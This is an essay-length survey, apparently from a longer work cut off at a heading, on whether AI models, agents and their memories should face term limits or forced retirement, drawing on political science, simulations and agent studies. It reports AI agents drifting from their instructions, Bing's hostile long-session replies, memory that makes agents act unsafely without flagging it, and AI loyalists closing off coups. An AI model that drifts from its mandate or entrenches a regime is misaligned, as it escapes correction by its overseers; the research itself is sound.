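# Term limits, sunset clauses and forced retirement for AI systems

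## What turnover rules are, and why AI systems raise the question

A turnover rule ends a tenure, a licence or a law at a time or event fixed in advance, unless stated conditions hold. Such rules are old. Roman law treated a power granted for a set period as refused once that period ended, and Thomas Jefferson wanted whole constitutions to expire. The main kinds differ in what they end and what can prevent that ending.

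A term limit caps how long or how many times a person may hold an office. Americans, for example, may elect the same president only twice. Mandatory retirement ends a career at a fixed age. British judges must retire at 75, a limit raised from 70 in 2022. For an AI system, the counterpart would be retirement after a fixed period in service. A sunset clause makes a law, agency or mandate lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons had such a clause, and it ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

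Re-licensing is a periodic examination that the holder must pass to continue. Airline pilots in the United States go through recurring checks of their flying and also face mandatory retirement at 65. The checks can catch a bad pilot well before that age, but the retirement rule applies no matter how well the pilot flies.

Model retirement is specific to AI. A company that sells access to an AI model first announces that it will withdraw the model, which the industry calls deprecation, and later withdraws it, which is the retirement itself. In July 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it would shut off a group of its older GPT-3 models, and it did so in January 2024. Model retirement differs from the other turnover rules because the seller chooses the date.

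All of these rules can remove a person or a law without anyone having to prove fault. Impeachment, dismissal and repeal require somebody to notice an error, collect evidence and persuade a body with the power to act, often against an incumbent who controls the records and has friends on that body. Re-licensing comes closest to a trial because an examiner assesses the holder, but the holder still has the burden of showing competence. Turnover rules also remove good presidents, able judges and sound laws, so the case for them has to rest on errors that people fail to notice, or notice and cannot agree about.

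### What ageing and death contributed

Human societies have never had to rely on written rules alone to replace officeholders, because every officeholder ages and dies. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which examines whether advanced AI could freeze features of society in place, lists ageing and death among the things that have unsettled states, along with foreign invasion, new technology and internal rebellion. An authoritarian regime runs a risk at every change of leader, because the new one may see things differently. Democracies go through a milder version of this all the time, as one generation of voters replaces another.

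The economist Bryan Caplan holds that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. According to the summary of his account in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, totalitarian regimes ended either through military defeat or because new leaders loosened the system. In the extracts from his chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), he writes that the Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao. He concludes, "Technologically, the great danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession."

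Anders Sandberg, a researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubts that ageing did so much to end dictators' rule. He explains his method in an interview, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Sandberg took political scientists' databases of how long leaders lasted and fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as age raises the chance of an event such as losing power. He then modelled a world in which leaders do not age. The average authoritarian ruler stayed in power four years longer than the normal average of 12 years or more. Sandberg says few dictators die at home in bed, and most fall to the dangerous people around them, who get tired of waiting. According to the interviewers, Caplan gave an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had achieved immortality.

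Five years after the interview, Forethought still listed Sandberg's results as forthcoming, so the four-year figure calls for some caution. Even if it is right, the two men are partly talking about different things. Sandberg estimates an average, while Caplan worries about the few rulers who have already disposed of their rivals, and an average is a poor guide to them. A scholar whom Meduza (2023) interviewed about Russia said that death in office becomes the main way out for personalist leaders who have lasted 20 years.

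A dictator's death in office usually doesn't end the regime. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases the regime was still intact the following year, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a summary of their study. Five years later, 76% of the regimes were still in power, they write in Good Authority. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor observes that death in office, unlike most other changes of leader, does not open a chance for regime change.

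This damages Caplan's argument less than it seems to. The two political scientists define a regime as the group in power and its rules for governing. By that definition, the Soviet regime survived Stalin's death and the Chinese regime survived Mao's, because the party stayed in power even though its policies changed. One contributor to a later discussion on Econlib suggests that policy tends to become more moderate because a dictator eliminates everyone as ruthless as himself, leaving only milder people to succeed him. North Korea may have avoided this by keeping the succession in the family, where the founder can choose and train an equally ruthless heir.

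So death has been a late and unreliable source of change, and the places with steady turnover got it from institutions. Since 1950 the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo attributes the difference to democratic institutions, which force regular turnover. Sandberg expects longer lives to do more harm in universities than in dictatorships, since a professor who never aged could hold a chair forever. He also favors an institutional limit, suggesting that perhaps nobody should keep the same job for more than a century.

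### Systems that do not age

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it exactly and keep it for as long as they maintain the storage. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own conversation or memory, and a company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once. An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps using tools, such as a database or a payment system, often with a stored memory of what it did before. An AI-run institution is an agency, company or fund in which such agents make the routine decisions under a written mandate.

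A model's weights do not age, and when one instance stops, the next starts from the same weights, so nothing happens that resembles a death in office. Researchers at Forethought make this point about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that such systems would not need to die, and that keeping copies in many places would protect them from accident and assassination. Copying does not require general intelligence, and every model now on sale can be copied.

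Sandberg's reassuring estimate does not carry over, because AI could also make rulers less vulnerable to the people around them, who in his account remove most rulers. Many coups succeed because soldiers or security forces launch them or stand aside. As Forethought argues, that route would close if AI systems that faithfully pursue the regime's goals replaced those supporters.

Suppose a ruler runs the same risk of losing power every year, which is a cruder assumption than Sandberg's. Average tenure is then one divided by that risk. The twelve-year average with ageing corresponds to a risk of about 8.3% a year, and the sixteen-year average without it to about 6.3%, so ageing accounts for a quarter of the total risk and rivals and other causes for the rest. Removing ageing alone adds only four years to the average tenure, but removing nine tenths of the other risks as well raises it to 160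 years.

An operator can give an AI system a death, but Liu (2026), in *Time Without Death*, argues that it is a different sort of death, since whoever set it can also cancel it, restore the system from a saved state or copy the weights elsewhere. Liu also tried to measure what is missing when death destroys nothing, by simulating populations of simple learning programs on a task that rewards accumulated skill. In one condition, each successor received a copy of the dying learner's skill. In the other, the skill vanished, and the successor had only what earlier learners had left in a shared record. Individual learners did about equally well, scoring 0.93 with copying and 0.92 without. But when Liu gave fresh, untrained learners only the shared record, they scored 0.93 with the record from populations without copying and 0.50, no better than chance, with the record from populations with copying.

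Liu built the difference in record-keeping into the design, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but does not show that mortal populations will naturally write things down. When Liu left record-keeping to evolve by selection, it mostly failed to. Still, anyone who has taken over a colleague's job will recognise the mechanism. People who expect to leave have a reason to record what they know in a form others can read, and therefore question, but copying removes that reason.

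Some writers conclude that AI systems should be designed to end. In the blog post *Mortal systems for intelligent immortality*, Yabluchanskiy proposes that every AI system have a stated domain, mandate and lifespan, using programmed cell death as the model. The analogy is suggestive but limited, because a body keeps working as it constantly loses cells, while an office that loses its only decision-maker still has claims to pay and no one to decide them.

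### Two senses of error correction

Engineers and political theorists both talk about correcting errors, and they mean nearly opposite things by it.

Digital error correction keeps stored data unchanged. The simplest version stores several copies of each piece of data and uses the majority value. If each copy has a 1% chance of damage, three copies give a wrong majority about 3 times in 10,000, and five copies about once in 100,000. The chance of error falls exponentially as copies are added, and more sophisticated codes give the same protection with much less extra storage. This assumes that each copy is damaged independently. A meteor that hits the computer would destroy every copy inside it, so a careful operator also keeps copies far away. Forethought argues that with both precautions, a detailed specification of someone's values could survive unchanged for millions or even billions of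 years.

Social error correction is the process by which a society finds and undoes its mistakes, as when a court overturns a precedent or a legislature repeals a law that turned out to be cruel. It succeeds when the stored rule changes. Digital error correction preserves mistaken rules as well as sound ones, so the better it works, the more a society depends on somebody deciding to change the rules. Customs handed down by word of mouth changed somewhat whether or not people wanted them to, because each generation garbled them a little.

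An AI system whose original values are stored perfectly might still drift from them as it learns, and Forethought considers its argument about stability less certain than its argument about storage. But an institution could prevent drift, for example by taking a majority vote among many systems or resetting a system to an earlier, tested state. If enough powerful institutions did this, the result could be lock-in, a state in which important features of society are very unlikely to change for a very long time.

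Anyone who wants democracy or basic rights to last wants a good deal of stability. The most attractive arrangement that Forethought describes is an institution that is stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. A turnover rule could be another such source. It would leave digital error correction in place and provide a regular occasion for social error correction.

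### An example: the benefits agency

Imagine a public agency that decides one million benefit claims a year. AI agents make the decisions, and a small human staff hears appeals. The agency licenses the model from a company, which keeps the weights. The agency itself keeps the case memory, a store of past claims, decisions and notes that the agents consult and add to, and carries it over from year to year. A written government mandate sets out who qualifies and how the agents should handle doubtful cases.

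Now suppose the agents misread one rule and treat a seasonal worker's summer wages as if the worker earned them all year. As a result, they wrongly refuse one claim in a hundred, which affects 10,000 people a year.

In an office of 500 human caseworkers who each decide 2,000 claims a year, a caseworker who misreads the rule affects at most those 2,000 claims. Colleagues who read the rule correctly may spot the mistake, and it ends when that caseworker leaves. A mistake in the office manual would outlast all 500 caseworkers, which is one reason legislatures attach sunset clauses to mandates as well as setting term limits for people. In the AI-run agency, every instance starts from the same weights and makes the same mistake, with no colleague who reads the rule differently. Each wrong refusal also goes into the case memory, where later agents find it and can treat it as precedent.

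The company may replace its model long before an official's term would have run out, but that would not solve the problem. The company will choose the date for its own reasons, and the agency will keep the case memory, which gains 10,000 more wrong refusals every year.

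## Deciding whether replacement would correct the error

Retiring the benefits agency's model might end the wrong refusals, or its successor might go on making them. Replacing an incumbent corrects an error only if the incumbent is the source of the error, the successor differs on that point, and something favours the better view over the worse one.

In the agency, the mistake about seasonal workers could come from the model's weights, the case memory or the mandate. If the mandate describes seasonal earnings so badly that most careful readers misunderstand it, a new model will probably misunderstand it too.

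The successor's general quality is weak evidence that it would correct the error. A new model can be faster, cheaper and more accurate on most claims and still misread this one rule, perhaps because both companies trained their models on the same flawed guidance.

Even a successor that differs from the old model may get a rule wrong that the old model had right. Replacement helps on balance only if it is more likely to correct an error than to introduce one. That requires a source of correction, such as an appeals office that publishes its reversals, a court, or clear evidence that the successor can take into account.

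### A model with two states

Whether replacement corrects an error depends heavily on the successor, as a simple model shows. Suppose that an incumbent is either mistaken or sound on some question and never changes its mind during its term of T years. When a mistaken incumbent leaves, its successor keeps the error with probability h, the inheritance rate. When a sound incumbent leaves, its successor brings in a new error with probability e. Real incumbents can also pick up new errors in office, which matters for how long a term should be.

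An error present at the start of a T-year term lasts for that term, and with probability h the next holder starts with the same error. The average total duration D therefore satisfies D = T + hD, so D = T/(1−h). With ten-year terms, an error lasts 100 years on average if h = 0.9 and 20 years if h = 0.5.

Let s be the long-run share of terms spent in error. A term is in error if the previous one was and the successor kept the error (probability h), or if the previous one was sound and the successor introduced a new error (probability e). So s = sh + (1−s)e, which gives s = e/(e+1−h). If e is 0.05, s is 33% when h is 0.9 and 9% when h is 0.5.

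T does not appear in the second formula, and the table shows the effect. In the last row, the successor inherits nothing from its predecessor, so h equals e.

| Inheritance rate h | Average life of an error, ten-year terms | Average life of an error, five-year terms | Long-run share of terms in error, any term length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,000 years | 500 years | 83% |
| 0.9 | 100 years | 50 years | 33% |
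| 0.5 | 20 years | 10 years | 9% |
| 0.05 | 10.5 years | 5.3 years | 5% |

Halving the term halves how long each error lasts, but it also halves each error-free period, because every succession is another chance to introduce an error. In this model, a legislature that shortens terms because it is worried about entrenched mistakes will get more frequent changes and the same amount of error. Lowering h from 0.9 to 0.5 helps far more.

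Term length still affects how quickly an office moves away from a known starting state. Suppose h = 0.9 and e = 0.05. If the incumbent is mistaken, the chance that the office is still in error after fifty years is 63% with ten-year terms and 46% with five-year terms. If the incumbent is sound, the chance of error after fifty years is 19% with ten-year terms and 27% with five-year terms. Short terms therefore suit an office that is probably in error now.

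Turnover can make error more likely than having no turnover at all. An incumbent that is never replaced stays right or wrong forever. If careful design has kept the chance that it is wrong to only 20%, replacing it every ten years with successors that inherit at 0.9 would raise the chance of error to 33% in the long run. Someone who most fears lock-in might accept that increase because mistakes would eventually end, rather than having a 20% chance of a permanent one, but someone who only counts wrong decisions would not.

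The model also gives a precise reason why something must favour the better view. If the office is exactly as likely to leave an error as to fall into one (1−h = e), it spends half its terms in error, however often the holder changes.

### Newcomers and the shared code

The two-state model assumes that the world does not change, and it does not explain where h and e come from. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) partly addresses both limitations with a simulation. The simulated organisation consists of 50 people and a shared code, meaning the procedures, norms and rules in which the organisation stores its beliefs. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with two possible values. At the start, each person randomly has a right belief, a wrong belief or no belief about each fact, and the code contains no beliefs.

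In each period, a person who disagrees with the code's view of a fact adopts that view with a fixed probability, which measures how quickly the organisation socialises its members. The code, in turn, learns only from people who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with the code on a fact, it may switch to their view, and a larger majority makes the switch more likely.

March ran each setting 80 times. With a fixed membership, the people and the code converged until they held the same belief about every fact, correct or not, and then nothing changed. Faster socialisation made them converge sooner and left the organisation with less knowledge. The code learns from people whose beliefs differ from it, and slow learners keep those differences for longer.

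He then added turnover. In each period every member had some chance of leaving and being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. This lowered the average member's knowledge, since newcomers know less than the people they replace. But where socialisation was fast, a moderate amount of turnover raised the knowledge in the code, because newcomers' beliefs differed from the code and were occasionally right where it was wrong. Where socialisation was slow, turnover only did harm, because the organisation already had enough disagreement and was losing people before it had learned from them.

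Turnover mattered most when reality changed. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in every period. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose for a while and then fell back to the level of chance, because a group in full agreement cannot detect changes in reality. When each member had a 10% chance of leaving per period, the code's knowledge stayed at a moderate level. In *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the simulation, a low rate of turnover again helped and offset the harm from fast socialisation.

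March's result depends on the assumption that the organisation's code learns only from people whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. He does not say how an organisation would identify these people, and he notes that nobody in the model observes reality directly. If the code learned from everyone, newcomers with random beliefs would mostly add guesses. The simulation assumes that the more accurate beliefs are selected, but a real institution would need a way to select them.

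The benefits agency resembles March's organisation with socialisation at its maximum. Its instances agree from their first day, so stopping some and starting others brings in no newcomers. Replacing the model might, but March warns that turnover does much less good when recruits already resemble the organisation's code, as a model trained on its predecessor's decisions would.

He also points out that in a changing world, each member does best with a permanent place in an organisation where everyone else is regularly replaced. So he expects people to press for tenure for themselves while restricting it for others.

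### When leaders and leading scientists die

The effects of replacing people are hard to study because people usually lose their positions for a reason. Voters throw out governments in recessions, so a recovery after an election may have little to do with the new government. Leaders' deaths from causes such as heart attacks are more useful to study because they have no particular connection to how the economy was doing that year.

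Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used deaths in office to test whether national leaders affect economic growth. In data on leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 who died in office of natural causes or accidents and for whom they could measure the effect on growth. They left out assassinations, which economic trouble might provoke. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of death, and tested whether the change was larger than the country's changes at other times.

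"Do Leaders Matter?" estimates that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, a large effect for one person. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986.

Those are the dramatic cases. Across all 57 deaths, growth changed by an average of −0.1 percentage points, which is close to zero. New leaders differed from old ones but were about as likely to be worse as better, so nothing favoured the better one in the sense used above. Neither the leader's age nor time in office predicted the change.

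The 2003 draft of Jones and Olken's *Do Leaders Matter?* reported that growth improved substantially after an autocrat died. In the 2005 version, growth rises by an average of 0.4 percentage points a year after an autocrat's death and falls by 0.5 points after a democrat's, and the difference between the two is not statistically significant. So the study is poor evidence that a dictator's death is good for the economy.

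Jones and Olken's study does support the view that replacing a leader matters more where the leader has more power. Among autocrats, the estimated effect of leader quality on growth rises to 2.1 percentage points a year, and it is strongest in regimes without political parties. Deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. There are at least two possible explanations. Parties and legislatures may constrain democratic leaders so tightly that mistakes in economic policy come from the institutions and outlast any leader. Or democratic leaders may resemble their successors, in which case, as Jones and Olken point out, their method would find no effect even if leaders mattered. The first explanation suggests changing the institutions, and the second suggests choosing successors differently.

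Choosing better successors would require recognising a good leader, and growth figures are little help with that. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. Leaders can matter in general even if any particular leader's record is too noisy to judge.

Science has a stronger filter, because researchers can ignore a newcomer's bad ideas and build on the good ones. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Several older studies found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) instead studied ordinary research and what happens to a field when its leading figure dies.

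They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They used an algorithm that groups papers by content, without using citations or co-authorship, to find 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked. They then compared these subfields with about 31,000 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

After a scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison fields, while papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%. The increase grew over time and after five years offset the collaborators' decline. Their papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while those in the least-cited quarter did not rise. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics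 but drew on newer research from outside it.

Few of the 452 stars were in a position to use grants or journals to keep rivals out. Only three had recently sat on the panels that award federal research grants, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. In an earlier working paper, they concluded that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". Fewer outsiders seem to have entered a field after a star's death where the star's collaborators held influential positions or received much of the funding, although most of these differences are too small to be sure of.

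How much of this is error correction is debatable. The new papers did not generally overturn the field's beliefs, and highly cited papers can be wrong. The study covers only the life sciences, and its authors advise against extending it to fields organised differently. Still, it is the best evidence that removing a successful incumbent who has not been found at fault can let in better ideas that the incumbent's presence had kept out. The new ideas came largely from outsiders, so a rule that handed the position to the incumbent's closest collaborator would probably have missed most of them.

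### Simulations of programmed death

Some biologists and computer scientists have asked whether a built-in lifespan can be an advantage in itself. The mainstream view in biology is that ageing has no purpose, an idea that *Can aging be programmed?* (Kowald and Kirkwood, 2016) traces to Peter Medawar. Accidents and predators kill most animals before old age, so natural selection does little to maintain old bodies.

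Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015), in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection*, argue that selection can also favour death directly. They simulated a grid in which each cell is empty, holds a renewable resource, or holds a consumer of that resource. Consumers spread into neighbouring cells that contain the resource, and occasionally exhaust their own cell, leaving it empty. Each consumer has an inherited chance of dying spontaneously, which mutation can raise or lower.

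A limited lifespan evolved at every setting of the growth and consumption rates tested. When single consumers were introduced into established populations, those whose descendants could evolve programmed death took over populations of immortals in roughly 1% to 2.5% of attempts. Immortals never took over a population with programmed death in several million attempts.

Mutants that live longer, or never die, leave more descendants at first, sometimes for hundreds of generations, but they deplete their surroundings, and their descendants inherit the damage. Groups whose members die sooner keep richer surroundings and eventually displace the longer-lived mutants. When consumers can spread so far that the whole population mixes, the damage no longer falls mainly on the descendants of those who caused it, and limited lifespans no longer evolve.

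The simulation gives turnover rules less support than the talk of programmed death might suggest, because it rewards lineages for surviving and its consumers have no beliefs to correct. One warning does carry over. A long-lived incumbent can look better than its alternatives for a very long time while harm builds up for whoever comes later, so a short trial comparing permanent and replaceable systems would tend to favour the permanent ones.

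Genetic algorithms are more relevant to the question because they search for correct answers. They keep a population of candidate solutions, combine and mutate the better ones, and repeat. In *Death in Genetic Algorithms*, Burkhardt and Yampolskiy (2021) tested several kinds of ageing on one problem, finding a short route through 100 cities. They ran each version 100 times, with 30 candidates and 20,000 generations.

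The version that replaced every candidate in every generation produced an average route of 2,618 units, far worse than the 837 from a version that kept the best 40% each time. Adding a maximum age of 25 generations to the second version, so that even the best candidates were eventually removed, cut the average to 817, a 2.3% improvement. Three gentler or more local forms of ageing improved results by between 0.2% and 0.6%.

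Burkhardt and Yampolskiy think that the age limit helps the search escape from solutions that are better than anything nearby but far from the best overall. That is plausible, but their claim that the results prove death to be an evolved characteristic goes further. They tested a single problem and chose the age limit by trying many values on that same problem, so some of the 2.3% may come from the tuning. The much larger gap, between 837 and 2,618, shows how much is lost by discarding everything at once. They also describe an earlier simulation by Mitteldorf and Martins, in which a lifespan that was too short always lost out and one that was too long made hardly any difference.

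AI researchers have used the same idea to design neural networks. In 2018, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google described a search method they called aging evolution. In each round, the program draws a small sample from the current population of designs, copies the best one with a small change, trains the copy, and discards the oldest design in the population, regardless of its score. The usual practice had been to discard the worst design.

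Aging evolution discards the oldest design because training involves luck. If only bad scores led to removal, a mediocre design that got a high score once could stay in the population and shape everything after it. Under aging evolution, a design can persist only through copies that also score well when the program trains them from scratch. This is the closest thing to a term limit in the simulations, and it suggests that term limits make sense when the measure of performance is so noisy that a good record might be an accident.

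### The case against replacing

Experienced holders know things that their successors do not, and every study above that measured the loss from replacing them found one. March's newcomers knew less than the people they replaced. The output of the dead scientists' collaborators fell by a fifth, and new entrants needed about five years to make up for it. In the two-state model, shorter terms leave the long-run share of error unchanged, so if each succession also causes some loss, frequent replacement seems entirely wasteful unless the present holder is probably mistaken.

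An organization loses less by replacing an AI system than by replacing a person. The benefits agency can go back to the old model if the new one turns out worse, whereas a government cannot bring back a president who has died. The agency can also give the new model the old one's case memory, although that would include every wrong refusal along with the useful experience. It would certainly lose its staff's familiarity with the old model, including their knowledge of which kinds of claim it tends to get wrong.

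A more serious objection is that a system that can be retrained doesn't need to be replaced. Officials hold on to their opinions, and removing them may be the only way to change the policy. But an AI model's developer can train it further on corrected examples, or the agency can add a sentence about seasonal workers to its instructions. If the agency discovers the misreading halfway through a ten-year term, correcting it the same week is plainly better than waiting for the term to end, which would mean another 50,000 wrong refusals.

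This objection seems right for errors that people have found and agree about. It has less force for errors that people have not noticed or cannot agree on, because retraining needs a target. If nobody knows about the seasonal workers, nobody will write the corrected examples, and routine retraining on the agency's own past decisions would teach the misreading again.

Retraining also produces new weights, so it makes sense to treat the result as a successor with its own inheritance rate, h. A small adjustment aimed at a different problem will probably leave the error in place, so its h is close to 1. An independently developed model might have a much lower h. The agency can run such a model on last year's claims and compare its results with the current model's. A cluster of disagreements about summer wages would show the staff where to look. The agency can do this without replacing the current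 model, so a good comparison may be more useful than a replacement. But an agency that never has to consider a successor has little reason to make the comparison.

### Whether old systems decay anyway

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal systems would keep their position long enough for any of this to matter. In his view, large and complex systems tend to rot. As an organism, a firm or a large piece of software adapts to its circumstances, its parts come to depend on one another, and each change becomes harder to make without breaking something else. Eventually it is too rigid to cope when conditions change, and younger rivals take over. He expects AI systems and world governments to rot in the same way, so he rejects the idea of an immortal AI that holds the same values and power forever.

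Anyone who has worked with old software will find this easy to believe. If true, it would also weaken the case for turnover rules, since decay would remove incumbents without anyone setting a date. But that depends on rivals being able to take over. A decaying firm loses customers to a better one, but a benefits agency may have no competitor and could go on deciding claims badly for decades.

Rigidity also makes the original mistake harder to fix in the meantime, because any change to the rule on seasonal wages now risks breaking other things. Hanson's argument gives no reason to think the mistaken parts decay first, and firms lose good practices along with bad ones.

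A model's weights do not age, so any deterioration would build up around the model, in its case memory, the connecting software and the instructions staff have added over the years. An operator who wants to keep the system can clear these away and restart from a copy saved in the first year. The restarted system would be as flexible as it was at the start, but if the misreading was in the weights, it would still refuse the same seasonal workers.

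## Choosing what is replaced, and by what

A turnover rule has to specify what ends. This is rarely a question with human officials, because one person holds the judgment, memory and authority, and takes the judgment and memory with them when they leave. In an AI-run office these are separate. The benefits agency can stop a running copy of its model and start another, empty the case memory, switch to a different model, change supplier or rewrite the mandate, and each change leaves the rest in place.

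| What ends | Errors that end with it | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|
| An instance | Confusion and drift that built up in its own run | Anything in the weights, the stored memory or the mandate |
| An agent's stored memory | Outdated facts, bad precedents, faulty rules that agents wrote for themselves | Whatever produced those entries and can produce them again |
| A model | Misreadings and habits from that model's training | Bad precedents in memory, a badly worded mandate, flaws that the developer's next model shares |
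| A lineage | Flaws that pass from model to model through training data, code or judgments | Flaws that unrelated models share, for example from the same public guidance |
| The supplier's contract | The supplier's default instructions and its own schedule for changing models | The same model, if the new supplier resells it, and everything the agency stores itself |
| The mandate of an AI-run institution | A wrong or badly worded rule | Precedents and habits that formed under the old mandate |

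The rows are ordered roughly from the smallest unit to the largest, but a larger unit doesn't always contain the smaller ones. For example, the agency owns its case memory, so ending the supplier's contract leaves every old refusal on file.

### Errors that build up during a long run

Microsoft introduced an early term limit on instances in February 2023. Its new Bing chatbot had been giving hostile and bizarre replies in long conversations, so the company capped each conversation at five exchanges, after which the user had to start a new one with the earlier text cleared. Microsoft said very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. It raised the cap to six within days.

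Researchers have since measured how agents fail over long runs. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on tasks made of many dependent steps. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden trail and could find each location only by inspecting the one before it. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time when the trail had two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time when it had sixteen.

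A constant error rate per step would produce a decline like this. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes sixteen steps without error in 72% of runs, and a hundred steps in 13%. But on long tasks the agents' average accuracy per step also fell, from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third.

Mittal also tested whether success fell because of the amount of text or the number of steps. Giving the agent a shortened history made success fall faster as tasks grew longer. Putting all the steps into a single prompt lowered success overall, but the rate of decline with task length stayed about the same. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters more. The tasks were artificial, most of the models were small or several generations old, and the success rates on the hidden trail seem to rest on about fifteen attempts each. Sixteen steps is therefore a poor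 guide to what current systems can manage, though the compounding effect applies to any agent that occasionally makes mistakes it cannot undo.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes sudden failures in a test where agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. The meltdowns were not clearly connected to the model running out of room for text. Systems usually handle long histories by summarising them, but the survey describes how a summary written to preserve what the task needs can drop a safety rule that has not come up yet.

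Agents can also drift away from their instructions, which researchers call goal drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) found that all the agents tested drifted more when a task was long, required them to adapt and put them under pressure to do something else. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Each model managed a simulated fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders pushed it to cut emissions. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept pursuing profit, with only minor fluctuations. This kind of drift has become less common, at least in this simulation.

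A fresh instance helps with some kinds of degradation and not others. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, distinguish four:

- Behavioural drift is a silent change in what an agent does, after a model update, an edit to its instructions or a shift in the cases it receives. If an update is responsible, every new instance will behave the same way.
- Adversarial erosion happens when attackers learn an agent's limits and write requests that stay just inside them. Restarting the same system gives them back the limits they have already studied.
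- Bias accumulation is a loop. A system with little data on some group sets stricter thresholds for it, blocks more of its requests, and counts the blocks as further grounds for strictness. Clearing those records breaks the loop, but it also returns the system to the shortage of data that started it.
- Calibration decay sets in when the world changes and the agent's settings do not. Going back to the original settings would usually make it worse.

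Marín and Chaudhary offer a theoretical framework and leave measurement for later. They argue that an agent without adaptive oversight will cross some limit within hundreds of operations of its first failure. They base this partly on Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026), which found detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions. Rath's figure comes from a simulation of 847 workflows, so it is weak evidence of how soon a deployed agent would drift.

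The benefits agency can easily avoid most within-run degradation by starting a new instance for each claim, because claims are separate from one another. A project that takes thousands of connected steps is harder to divide, and whoever ends an instance halfway through has to pass its notes to the next one.

### Errors in stored memory

Those notes can themselves cause problems. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent accumulates ordinary memories with no attacker involved. They saved copies of an agent's memory at different points, then ran the same requests with each copy and with no memory at all, so they could attribute the additional unsafe replies to the memory.

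In a simulated medical office and a simulated university registrar's office, the rate of unsafe replies usually rose as the memory grew. With memory designs that search widely through the past, the rate reached 30% to 50% of test requests. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose these requests because they tended to cause trouble, so the everyday rate would be much lower. With a design that kept only recent exchanges, the rate stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%. One assistant used an old postal code from memory although the message it was answering contained the correction. Another system had stored a range of severance payments from two employees' emails, and it told a third employee to expect £20,000, a figure that was in neither email.

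The rise also occurred in agents that work directly with a user's files and passwords, running on models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of these agents flagged that it was doing something unsafe.

Keeping only recent exchanges works like a sunset clause for individual memories, because each one lapses unless something renews it. The drawback is that the system also loses useful experience.

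Deleting only the bad entries may not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop they call error reproduction. An agent writes itself a faulty rule, follows it on later tasks, and then draws new rules from the records of those tasks. Deleting the original rule leaves the records and the later rules in place. Suppose an agent in the benefits office wrote the note "annualise summer wages" in its first month. Deleting that note in the third year would leave years of refusals based on it, from which another agent could infer the same rule.

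Wang and colleagues found associations between agents' earlier and later rules, which are consistent with the loop but do not prove it. They propose keeping the record of what happened, writing new guidance for each task, and discarding that guidance afterwards. They compared this design with seven others on three sets of tasks, using three models, and it had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of task set and model. With one model, agents completed 96% of simulated household tasks, against 85% when they stored rules. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the records still contain actions agents took under bad guidance, so the design weakens the loop but does not eliminate it.

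Errors in an agent's starting memory do damage quickly. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that one agent's performance dropped sharply within 500 runs after errors were added to its starting memory. Restoring an earlier memory would be the obvious cure, but *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found only 27 that included any form of rollback. An agency that wants to be able to end its agents' memory should therefore ask for rollback before it buys the system.

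### Successors that inherit errors

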